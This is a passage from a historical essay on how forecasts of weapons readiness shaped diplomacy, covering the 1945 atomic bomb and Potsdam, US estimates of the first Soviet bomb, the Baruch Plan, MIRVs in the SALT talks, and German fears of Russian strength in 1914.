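The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Truman could have waited to learn whether he had a working bomb without planning to threaten Stalin with it. Bernstein reads Stimson's advice roughly this way. Stimson wanted to avoid a showdown and to put off some negotiations until the government knew whether it would have to make concessions. Truman knew that no bomb could fall on Japan before early August, so he was not waiting for a public display. The records that two men made independently at the time are good evidence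 that the test affected the date of the conference, but much weaker evidence of what Truman meant to do if it succeeded.

On 6 June, Truman and Stimson agreed to tell the Soviets nothing about the bomb until the first one had fallen on Japan. They also discussed what concessions the United States might seek in return for then taking the Soviet Union into an atomic partnership. Truman said he had been thinking of the settlement of the Polish, Romanian, Yugoslav and Manchurian problems. Neither man talked of using the bomb as an explicit threat or defined the partnership.

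Meanwhile the government kept preparing in case the bomb failed. On 18 June Truman approved an invasion of the Japanese island of Kyushu for about 1 November, which was expected to cause perhaps 30,000 American casualties in the first month. He also said he wanted to get as much Soviet help against Japan as possible at Potsdam. When McCloy suggested warning the Japanese emperor about the bomb, others objected that nobody could be sure it would work.

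The conference opened on 17 July, the day after the test, and closed on 2 August. If the test had been delayed another three weeks, Truman would have gone through the whole conference without knowing whether he had a bomb. An error of a few weeks can ruin a plan that depends on a particular week, even though it would hardly matter in a forecast made years ahead.

### The surrender terms waited too

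Stimson put off a second decision because of the bomb, and this delay may have done more harm. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged Truman to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor. Grew had been ambassador in Tokyo and thought fear for the throne was the greatest obstacle to surrender. Truman sent him to consult the military leaders. At a meeting the next day Stimson said that he was inclined to agree but that this was not the time, and Marshall supported him.

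Grew recorded only that there were "certain military reasons, not divulged". Stimson wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because he could not mention the bomb in front of some of those present, even though it would govern the whole situation. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, concludes that Stimson was still unsure how to fit the bomb into diplomacy and assumed that the question of terms could wait until the bomb was closer to ready. After the war, Stimson gave another reason, that a concession during the battle of Okinawa might have looked weak. Malloy notes that no account of the meeting written at the time mentions Okinawa.

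William Castle, a former State Department official, suspected that Stimson and Marshall wanted the war to last long enough to try the bomb on Japanese cities. Neither Malloy nor Bernstein accepts this. Stimson expected to offer Japan better terms later, and on 2 July he proposed guaranteeing the throne.

By then the offer was harder to make. Officials had chosen targets and planned an invasion without deciding what surrender terms they would accept. Byrnes, now secretary of state, removed the guarantee from the draft warning to Japan. On 24 July Stimson (1945) wrote in his diary that he had asked Truman to reassure the Japanese privately if the emperor's position was the only thing keeping them from surrendering. In 1948 he conceded that historians might find that the United States had prolonged the war by waiting to state its terms. Whether it did remains uncertain. The historian Herbert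 Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even if Truman had made the emperor's position clear.

In the simple model of waiting, a developer can return to the same offer later. Stimson assumed he could too. His estimate of when the bomb would be ready was accurate, but while he waited, other people made decisions that removed some of his options.

### The test and the telegram

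Truman wrote in his diary on 17 July that Stalin's demands were dynamite, but that he had some dynamite of his own that he wasn't exploding yet. At that point he had received only brief word of the test. Groves's full report reached Potsdam on 21 July, and Truman said it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence", according to Stimson's diary, quoted in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Churchill found Truman "a changed man" who stood up to the Russians and told them flatly which demands they could not have.

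Truman now wanted to know whether he still needed the Soviet Union in the war, and on 23 July Stimson asked Marshall. Bernstein quotes Stimson's note that Marshall felt the new weapon made Soviet help unnecessary for conquering Japan, while Burr says that Marshall was not sure. The next day Stimson told Truman about "the implication that could be inferred" from what Marshall had said, which suggests that Marshall had not been fully direct.

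Marshall was clearer that Soviet troops, already on the Manchurian border, could march in and take what they wanted even if Japan surrendered first. The bomb therefore could not keep the Soviets out, even if it made their help unnecessary. American policy on Soviet entry was also inconsistent. On 24 July Truman and Churchill approved a military plan that still included encouraging it, and on 3 August Truman told associates that the United States did not need the Russians.

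On the evening of 23 July Stimson also received a telegram with the latest bomb schedule. One bomb of the tested type would be ready in the Pacific about 6 August and another about 24 August. About three more would follow in September, and monthly output might rise to seven or more in December. Stimson showed the telegram to Truman, who was "highly delighted" and said that it gave him his cue for the warning to Japan. The United States, Britain and China issued that warning, the Potsdam Declaration, on 26 July. The expected readiness date therefore helped set the timing of the ultimatum.

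Even with accurate dates, Truman may have misunderstood how soon one bomb would follow another. The telegram covered only the tested implosion type, and the gun-type bomb would be ready at nearly the same time. Wellerstein doubts that Truman realised two bombs would fall in quick succession, followed by a pause of at least a week. On 14 August, while waiting for Japan's formal surrender, Truman told a British diplomat that he had no alternative but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) points out that he may not have known that no bomb would be available for another week.

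### What Stalin knew and how he responded

On 24 July Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic. Byrnes later said he had feared that Stalin would declare war on Japan at once if he understood how important the weapon was.

Stalin apparently did understand. Groves's April memorandum noted that the Soviet government had been using spies and diplomats to find out about the project since early 1943. Stimson knew about the spying, but in December 1944 he wrongly told Roosevelt that the Soviets had "not yet gotten any real knowledge" of the work. Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, had passed on a great deal.

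This weakened the trade that Truman and Stimson had discussed on 6 June. They hoped to exchange atomic partnership for concessions in Europe and Asia, but Stalin was already getting some of what they had to offer without making concessions in return. On 8 August he told Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, that Soviet scientists were working on a bomb of their own. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa finds this conversation startling and sees it as evidence that Stalin took the bomb seriously.

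Stalin may still not have known when the Americans planned to use the bomb. He told Truman on 17 July that the Soviet Union would enter the war on 15 August, but he had said he would first wait for a treaty in which China accepted the Yalta terms. Byrnes therefore tried to obstruct the Chinese-Soviet talks. According to an aide's notes from 20 July, he hoped the Chinese would hold firm, keeping the Soviets out of the war until Japan surrendered. By 24 July he hoped only that the Soviets would have less time to press their claims against China.

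The plan failed. The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, Stalin declared war two days later, and Soviet troops entered Manchuria on 9 August. China did not sign the treaty until 14 August. According to the editors' commentary on Truman's diary in *American Heritage*, Stalin brought the attack forward because of Hiroshima and the fear that the fighting would end without him. He had promised at Yalta to enter the war within three months of Germany's surrender, and 8 August was exactly three months after it, but that doesn't explain why he stopped waiting for the treaty. He took what he could while there was still time, as one might expect of a state when a rival's new weapon is about to reduce its share. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would limit Soviet gains in China, but it probably led Stalin to take them sooner.

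### What the bomb bought

Bernstein thinks the bomb made Truman firmer at Potsdam and probably led him to push the Soviets harder to open up Eastern Europe. Bernstein is less sure that it changed the substance of American policy. One possible exception is Germany, where Byrnes accepted a reparations policy that allowed the country's division, probably because the bomb could replace a united Germany as a counterweight to Soviet power.

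The United States got very little of what Truman had listed on 6 June. By the end of August, Soviet troops held Manchuria, and communists dominated the governments of Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia. But the United States avoided making further concessions for Soviet help against Japan. It also kept control of the occupation of Japan, though Stimson had worried that the Soviets would claim a share. When Stalin asked for part of the northern island of Hokkaido, Truman refused.

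Byrnes expected more from the bomb once the world had seen it. Before the foreign ministers met in London in September, Stimson wrote that Byrnes was counting on having the bomb "in his pocket, so to speak, as a great weapon". Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Molotov laughed when Byrnes answered that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket and that he would use his if Molotov did not stop stalling.

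The London conference ended without agreement. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told Truman that the bomb had "overshadowed" it. Harriman suggested from Moscow that the pressure had not worked because it made the Soviet leaders feel less secure. They had relied on the Red Army for their security, and the bomb offset it, so their old sense of insecurity must have returned. He thought this partly explained Molotov's aggressiveness in London. A leader who feels weaker may concede less if he thinks any concession will invite more demands.

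Unlike Byrnes, Davies already doubted at Potsdam that the bomb would give the Americans much of an advantage over the Soviets. Stimson had written of the bomb as a master card in May, but by September he was urging Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling it.

### The dispute over atomic diplomacy

Gar Alperovitz began the modern argument with *Atomic Diplomacy* in 1965. In his account, American leaders delayed a confrontation with Stalin until the bomb was ready. He argues that they could have ended the war without it by softening the surrender terms and letting a Soviet declaration of war push Japan to surrender, but that they used it largely because of the Soviet Union.

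Bernstein agrees that officials thought about the Soviets constantly, but he gives those thoughts a smaller role. He finds no support in the available records for Alperovitz's claim that Stimson proposed a strategy of delay in late April. He also argues that officials had long assumed they would use the bomb as soon as they had it, mainly to end the war quickly. He thinks they would have used it in the same way even if Russia had not existed. He sees impressing Stalin as a bonus that gave them one more reason not to reconsider.

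Hasegawa is closer to Alperovitz on some points. He argues that Truman knew Japan would reject a surrender demand that did not mention the emperor, and that he needed the rejection to justify using the bomb. He also believes that the Soviet invasion did more than the two atomic bombs to persuade Japan's leaders to surrender. Richard Frank, another historian of the surrender, considers the invasion significant but not decisive.

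The size of the American misjudgement depends on whether Frank or Hasegawa is right. On Frank's account, the officials who decided in late July that they could do without the Soviets were roughly correct, whereas on Hasegawa's they were dismissing the event that would bring about the surrender. Truman himself had given Soviet entry a good deal of weight. On 17 July, after Stalin told him when it would come, he wrote "Fini Japs when that comes about", although historians dispute exactly what he meant.

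The historians also disagree about how much the forecast affected American diplomacy. Alperovitz argues that the expected readiness date shaped it from April onwards, while Bernstein argues that the date delayed a conference and some negotiations. If Maddox and Kolko are right, Truman might well have met Stalin in July even without a bomb to wait for. The diaries fit Bernstein's version best, since they show officials waiting for the test but don't show an agreed plan to confront Stalin after it.

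### The date or the payoff

American estimates of when the bomb would be ready were nearly right in 1945, though not in 1942. The claim that the Americans misjudged what the bomb would gain them needs some qualification.

American officials overestimated the bomb's effect on Stalin and underestimated its effect on Japan. They planned to drop at least three bombs in August and more in September, and they often assumed that the war might continue even then. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the army's air forces, later said that Japan's abrupt surrender was more or less a surprise. Truman had left officials at home unprepared for it, which damaged his plans for stabilising the economy.

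Truman never offered Stalin the bargain of 6 June, so Stalin never rejected it, and nobody knows what concessions he would have made for a real atomic partnership. The events of 1945 are mainly evidence against Byrnes's cruder idea that Stalin would make concessions simply because only the Americans had the bomb.

American officials overestimated the bomb's payoff partly because they misjudged when the Soviets would have their own. Groves told Stimson's advisory committee that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build one, and Byrnes accepted this estimate. A twenty-year monopoly would have been worth far more in negotiations than the four-year monopoly the United States actually had.

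Truman could have been right to postpone the conference until the bomb was tested even if he badly overestimated what it would get from Stalin. The wait was only about two months, and a short wait can be worthwhile even for a small gain. In the earlier example of a waiting developer, the developer would still wait for a weapon it expected within about 16 months if the gain were only a tenth as large. The overestimate did more harm in September, when the bomb was ready and Byrnes relied on it to win concessions that Molotov did not make.

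## Expecting a lead to last too long: the Soviet bomb and multiple warheads

In 1945 American officials knew quite accurately when their own bombs would be ready, but they were much less accurate about the first Soviet bomb. Most expected their monopoly to last well beyond 1949, when it ended. In theory, expecting a rival's weapon too late leads a government to put off limits it will later want. The error may have mattered less than it seems, because Stalin might have refused any limits. The United States had another temporary lead during the arms talks of 1969–72, in missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target.

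### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The table shows what Americans had predicted, based on Gordin, Atomic Archive, Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What it referred to | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
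| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Three or four years | A Soviet bomb | 1947–48 |
| Stimson's advisory committee, June 1945 | Three to ten years | The American lead in factories for making bombs | 1948–55 |
| Groves to the War Department, September 1945 | Five years for the industrial problems with a major effort, seven to ten at a peacetime pace | Solving the scientific and industrial problems | 1950–55 |
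| Groves to the House, October 1945 | Five to 20 years | Another great power repeating the American project | 1950–65 |
| Groves to the Senate, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | A Soviet bomb built in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | Five years | Any of several countries making atomic weapons | 1951 |
| US intelligence, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | A bomb at the production stage, with a stockpile by 1956 | 1950–53 |
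| CIA, December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | Producing a bomb | 1953 or later |
| CIA, July 1948 and again on 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | Completing the first bomb | 1953 |

Bush and Conant's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb was almost exactly right if they were counting from the first American bomb, but a little too early if they were counting from the day they wrote.

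Groves's three forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because he attached different conditions to them. He told the House that the time would depend on how hard the other country tried and how far it "threw security to the winds". The 15 to 20 years he gave the Senate assumed complete secrecy. But a listener who remembered only the numbers would have thought the longest likely wait had doubled in two months.

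Steury points out that the CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. The date implied by the popular forecast of "five years" kept moving later, while the CIA's range barely changed in three years, even though its analysts had new evidence. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr 2009).

### Why the forecasts were late

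The analysts had very little direct evidence. The Soviet security police ran the programme deep inside the country, and the United States had no agents there. By March 1948, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. The analysts therefore relied on what they thought they could measure, above all uranium.

The United States and Britain had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium supply. The best American ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet engineers sometimes had to use ore with only 1 or 2 percent. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a large programme.

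They also had evidence that pointed the other way. Starting in December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making distilled calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. According to Steury, so much calcium of such purity could only have had a nuclear use, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

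In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to be meant for two large plutonium reactors. But they calculated that the Soviet Union didn't have the uranium for them, so they concluded that the programme was going badly and had at most a very small pilot reactor. They wrote that even if the Soviets matched the American pace from then on, January 1950 was "the absolute lower limit" for a bomb. That summer the CIA's source obtained papers showing that three rail cars of the calcium had gone to a uranium plant near Moscow. In December the analysts nevertheless postponed the earliest date to 1951.

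In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946. The analysts had a well-placed source whose reports conflicted with the old surveys, but they doubted the reports rather than the surveys. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Hillenkoetter (1948) told Truman that the Soviet Union had more uranium than the CIA had thought and could therefore build more bombs. He still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

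The analysts also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project, although Soviet scientists had advantages the Americans had lacked. The Soviets knew that a bomb would work, and they had a detailed official American history of the project, which their secret police printed in 30,000 copies. Groves had supported its publication in the mistaken belief that it would help the Soviets little. Burr estimates that spying saved them another year or two. Groves knew more about the spying than any of the other forecasters, but he seems not to have allowed for it.

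American intelligence tracked the wrong technology too. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. The CIA knew the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but it didn't know they had chosen graphite as the quicker option, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

Many officials also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. A popular joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes Groves, who in 1948 called the comparison between the two countries' industries "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

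Gordin found that people with more access to secret information often gave later dates. Groves knew that he had cornered the known uranium, and most outside commentators did not. As an engineer, he also thought that the hard part of making a bomb was the industry, whereas many physicists thought it was the physics, which they expected Soviet scientists to master in a few years. The physicists came closer to the right date, but not because they understood the obstacles better. Gordin thinks that the uranium shortage and weak industry did slow the Soviet programme most, as Groves had predicted, but that Groves did not foresee how much Stalin would force the country to sacrifice to overcome them. Bush and Conant are a large exception to Gordin's pattern, because they were among the best-informed people in the country and gave the shortest forecast in the table.

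*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes a vicious circle in which poor intelligence led to forecasts that put the Soviet bomb too far off, and those forecasts made better intelligence seem less urgent. After the war the government broke up the organisation that had correctly judged the German bomb programme, and it was slow to build another. The CIA office responsible for the forecasts wrote about 80 intelligence estimates between 1946 and 1949, but Steury found that none was devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

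### What officials did with the forecasts

Officials who expected a short monopoly tended to want an agreement, while those who expected a long one tended to want to use the monopoly to their advantage. Bush and Conant, who expected a short one, wanted all countries to exchange scientific information under an international organisation that could enter any atomic laboratory or factory. Burr reports that two historians trace Bush and Conant's memorandum to Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that the United States and Britain could keep a monopoly after the war. Groves, who expected the monopoly to last 20 years, thought the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage.

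With the same discount factor as before (0.9), a 20-year advantage is worth about 8.8 times as much as a one-year advantage, and a four-year advantage about 3.4 times as much. Someone who agreed with Groves that the monopoly would last 20 years should therefore have demanded about two and a half times as much for giving it up as someone who expected it to last four.

Preferences may also have shaped the forecasts. The air force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favoured early dates for the Soviet bomb, while the navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, favoured late dates. Supporters of international control also had a reason to stress early dates.

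Stimson tried to find a policy that would be right whenever the Soviet Union got the bomb. In April, in his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he warned Truman that the United States would almost certainly not keep its lead indefinitely. At Potsdam in July, he still wanted to use that lead to press for more freedom inside the Soviet Union. By September he had changed his mind. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that whether Russia took four years or 20 to get the bomb mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. He proposed a direct offer to Moscow, under which the United States would stop making and improving bombs, and perhaps lock away the ones it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain accepted the same limits. He admitted that this might help the Soviets get a bomb a little sooner.

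His deputy and successor, Robert Patterson, supported him. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson used the same range of four to 20 years and emphasised the upper end. He argued that the monopoly would end even on the longest forecast, so the United States should try to prevent an arms race while it was still ahead. But the range was so wide that anyone who preferred to wait could find support in it too.

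The cabinet discussed Stimson's plan with little enthusiasm on 21 September, his last day in office. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes how the discussion turned to whether the United States should share the secret of the bomb, which was not the core of the plan. Polls that month found that about 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen surveyed opposed sharing atomic secrets. Truman told Stimson that he agreed with him but never fully committed himself. In October, Byrnes said he would urge Truman to procrastinate. In November, Byrnes and Truman adopted a plan by Bush for cooperation in stages through the United Nations. Byrnes liked it partly because it let him put off dealing directly with the Soviets on the substance.

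### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and the plants needed to make bombs. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the proposal but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement later.

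The two governments could not agree on the order of the steps because each feared being weaker halfway through. Under Baruch's plan, according to Atomic Archive, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, and only once each stage of control was working. One of the first steps would be a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States could have pulled out afterward with its bombs intact and a much better idea of when the Soviets would have their own. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking the Soviets to reveal the state of their research and the size of their uranium reserves, their only two cards, before it decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any.

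Baruch made little effort to find a compromise, and his confidence in the American lead seems to have been one reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes his view that the United States could get what it wanted if it insisted: "After all, we've got it and they haven't". The Endowment attributes the plan's failure partly to growing faith that American superiority would last.

Zaidi and Dafoe also think that this belief weakened American support for international control, but they give two other reasons for the weak support. Officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe after most American troops had gone home, and that even a brief monopoly would give them diplomatic leverage. A correct forecast would not have removed either reason. Officials also overestimated the existing American arsenal. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed it held 196 bombs, when it held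 about seven.

On 31 December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Would Stalin have refused any plan?

The late forecasts probably did not prevent a treaty, because Stalin was unlikely to sign one. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were so many obstacles to an agreement that better-informed American policy would probably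 not have produced one.

Stalin made a small concession in November 1946, when he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international control, with inspection bodies, under the Security Council. But the Soviet Union had a veto there, and one of its scientific advisers had recently warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the cables between Stalin and Molotov and finds no proof in them that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

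Most of this evidence concerns Baruch's plan, which would have left the Americans with their bombs until a late stage. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Nobody made Stalin the offer Stimson had suggested. He would probably have refused it too, since a halt in 1945 would have left the Americans with a proven design and the Soviets without one. Still, an early refusal might have shown Washington how badly he wanted a bomb, and perhaps led it to watch his programme more closely.

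A correct forecast could also have been dangerous, because it would have given officials more reason to consider a preventive attack than they had when they thought they had until 1953. Zaidi and Dafoe include a successful American strike on the Soviet programme among the few unlikely circumstances in which international control might have come about.

### The shock of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. This time scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

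Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months" and that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise. He was counting from mid-1950, a date he had called only "remotely possible" the year before. Measured from the date he had called most probable, the error was almost four years. One senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

In January 1950 Truman ordered that work go ahead on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In April, officials completed NSC 68, a report that called for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet test. According to Burr, the Soviet bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. The United States had not obtained limits on atomic weapons while it was ahead, and it now had to rearm in a hurry.

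Some analysts went from underestimating Soviet progress to overestimating it. In October 1949 air force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. It therefore had a sizeable force at about the time the CIA had thought most probable for its first bomb. The CIA had expected such a force even later.

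### A lead in multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. MIRVs can make it tempting to strike first, because one missile may destroy several of the enemy's missiles on the ground. The United States first tested them in flight in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union opened in November 1969, so negotiators had only about seven months to agree on a ban before deployment began.

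American officials disagreed about how close the Soviets were to having MIRVs. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (Laird, 1969) reported new tests of the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. Some of these missiles carried three warheads, and Pentagon officials suspected this was a step towards MIRVs. CIA analysts correctly doubted that the Soviets could aim the three separately. The dispute was an obstacle to starting the talks, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII*.

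Kienenger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority but underestimated how fast the Soviet programme would move. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. It was roughly five years behind the United States at both steps, not much longer than the gap between the two countries' first atomic tests.

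Officials did not think the lead would last forever. In May 1972, when Nixon was about to sign the first SALT agreements, the government's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) listed the criticisms officials expected, including that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in the number of missiles. One of the agreements froze the number of missile launchers for five years but set no limit on warheads. The Soviet MIRV tests came in the second year of the freeze.

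### Why the talks produced no ban

The State Department supported a ban on MIRVs, which the White House and the Pentagon opposed. Spiers (1970), who headed the department's politico-military bureau, wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a ban combined with very low limits on missile defences would best serve American security. He was not sure that the Soviets would agree, but wanted the delegation to find out.

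That April in Vienna, the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, with no inspections and no limit on tests. Each proposal suited the side that made it. The Americans had been testing for more than 18 months and could accept a halt, but a test ban would have left the Soviets permanently behind. The Soviets could accept a production ban without inspections because the Americans would have had no good way to verify compliance.

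Verification was difficult because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Flight tests are much easier to observe, however, and a country is unlikely to rely on MIRVs it has never tested. In a document published by the National Security Archive, a government advisory committee suggested adding a test ban to the Soviet proposal and thought the United States could then monitor Soviet activities well enough. But the American negotiators never offered a ban without inspectors, and the difficulty of verification doesn't fully explain why.

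Soviet missile defences were a separate motive for MIRVs. A defender has to shoot down every warhead, so MIRVs are a cheap way to overwhelm a defence. The Soviets had built one around Moscow, and American officials worried that they might also convert their large network of anti-aircraft missiles to missile defence. In a March 1970 phone call (*Telecon*, 1970), Kissinger said that officials needed to meet to discuss MIRVs, missile defences and the possible conversion of anti-aircraft missiles together. Officials who wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet defences would have wanted them even if they had known exactly when the Soviets would have their own.

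This motive lost most of its force in May 1972, when a treaty limited each country to two defended sites. The United States kept deploying MIRVs, which now also helped make up for the larger number of Soviet missiles. That advantage would last only until the Soviets had MIRVs too, so its value did depend on when they got them. If a late error affected American policy on MIRVs, it probably did so more in 1972 than in 1970.

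Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 trying to get the Soviets to limit their MIRVs. On 3 December 1974 he told reporters that he regretted not having considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the talks began. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his arms control record. But he was talking about the consequences of MIRVs, not when the Soviets would get them. He could have predicted the 1973 tests exactly and still regretted his choice, so the remark adds little to Kienenger's case that Kissinger had the date wrong.

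Moscow might have rejected a ban on MIRV tests in 1970 even if it required no inspectors, because the United States had already tested MIRVs, the Soviet Union had not, and Moscow would have had to trust the Americans not to deploy them. But the United States could then have offered to trade away MIRVs before the Soviets were able to build any. By November 1974 both countries had tested them, and President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each. The Soviet missiles were generally larger, so they could carry more warheads.

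## Believing that a rival is closer than it is

After misjudging the date of the first Soviet bomb, American officials were surprised again in 1950, when North Korea invaded the South and China joined the war. They began to expect a Soviet attack much sooner. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, thought it might be only eight months away, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*. He and others talked of striking first, but the government chose a massive military build-up.

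A government that expects a rival's weapon to be ready sooner than it will be may attack, rush to arm, or give in to a threat that the rival cannot yet carry out. The choice depends largely on how much the government would lose by attacking. The United States armed against the Soviet Union, which could retaliate with atomic bombs, but invaded Iraq, which had none.

### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

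German war plans depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. In a two-front war, most of the German army would try to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had fully assembled its forces in the east. To shorten that delay, Russia was planning new railways towards its western border, paid for with French loans. In the summer of 1914 it also adopted a "Great Programme" to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917.

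Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had wanted war even before that. At a meeting with Kaiser Wilhelm II in December 1912, he called war inevitable and added "the sooner, the better", according to *The War Council (December 1912)* in German History in Documents and Images. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz preferred to wait another year and a half. Moltke objected that the army's position would only get worse, because Germany had less money for arms than its opponents.

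By 1914 Moltke had warned in a memorandum, described by the blog Wiser Today (2007), that Russia could field a modernised and stronger army by 1917. In the spring of 1914 he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Germany had to fight a preventive war while it could still "more or less pass the test" (quoted in Mental Floss, *Moltke Calls War Without Delay*). Jagow shared the fear but was less eager to act on it. On 18 July 1914 he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came.

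The 1917 date was realistic in that it was Russia's own target. Nobody knows whether Russia would have met it, because war broke out within weeks of the programme's adoption. There is a stronger case that the Germans misjudged how well Russia would fight. Russian troops invaded East Prussia in the third week of the war, sooner than German planners had expected, but the Germans destroyed one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg before the end of August. The July crisis is therefore better evidence that an approaching date can make leaders more willing to fight than it is that German leaders had the date wrong.

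Historians disagree about how much the date mattered. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* describes generals who wanted to fight while Germany still had a real chance of winning. David Kaiser's *Germany and the Origins of the First World War* explains Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany deliberately brought about a European war to become a world power. If Fischer is right, the Russian programme may have affected when Germany went to war, but it was not the main reason. Other historians think that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without a wider war, but accepted the risk of one partly because he expected Germany's chances to decline.

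Moltke was also more set on war than the civilians. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, contrasts his advice to Jagow with the views of the Kaiser and the political leadership. The editor of Moltke's memorandum denied that it called for a preventive war, because it planned well ahead, asking for universal conscription by October 1915 at the latest. But a general who feared how strong Germany's rivals would be by 1917 had reason to want both more soldiers and an early war.

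If only the date had mattered, Germany could have waited until 1916, like the person in the ten-year example. But Russia was growing stronger gradually, and 1914 offered advantages that might not return. According to Lambi's *Epilogue*, German officers thought that the Russian army lacked confidence, that the change to a longer term of military service had left the French army poorly trained, and that German artillery was better. Germany could also count on Austria-Hungary to fight, because the crisis began as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

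### American estimates of Soviet missiles

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. It began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The table compares American estimates with the numbers analysts later found. It draws on *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Most of the figures count launchers rather than missiles.

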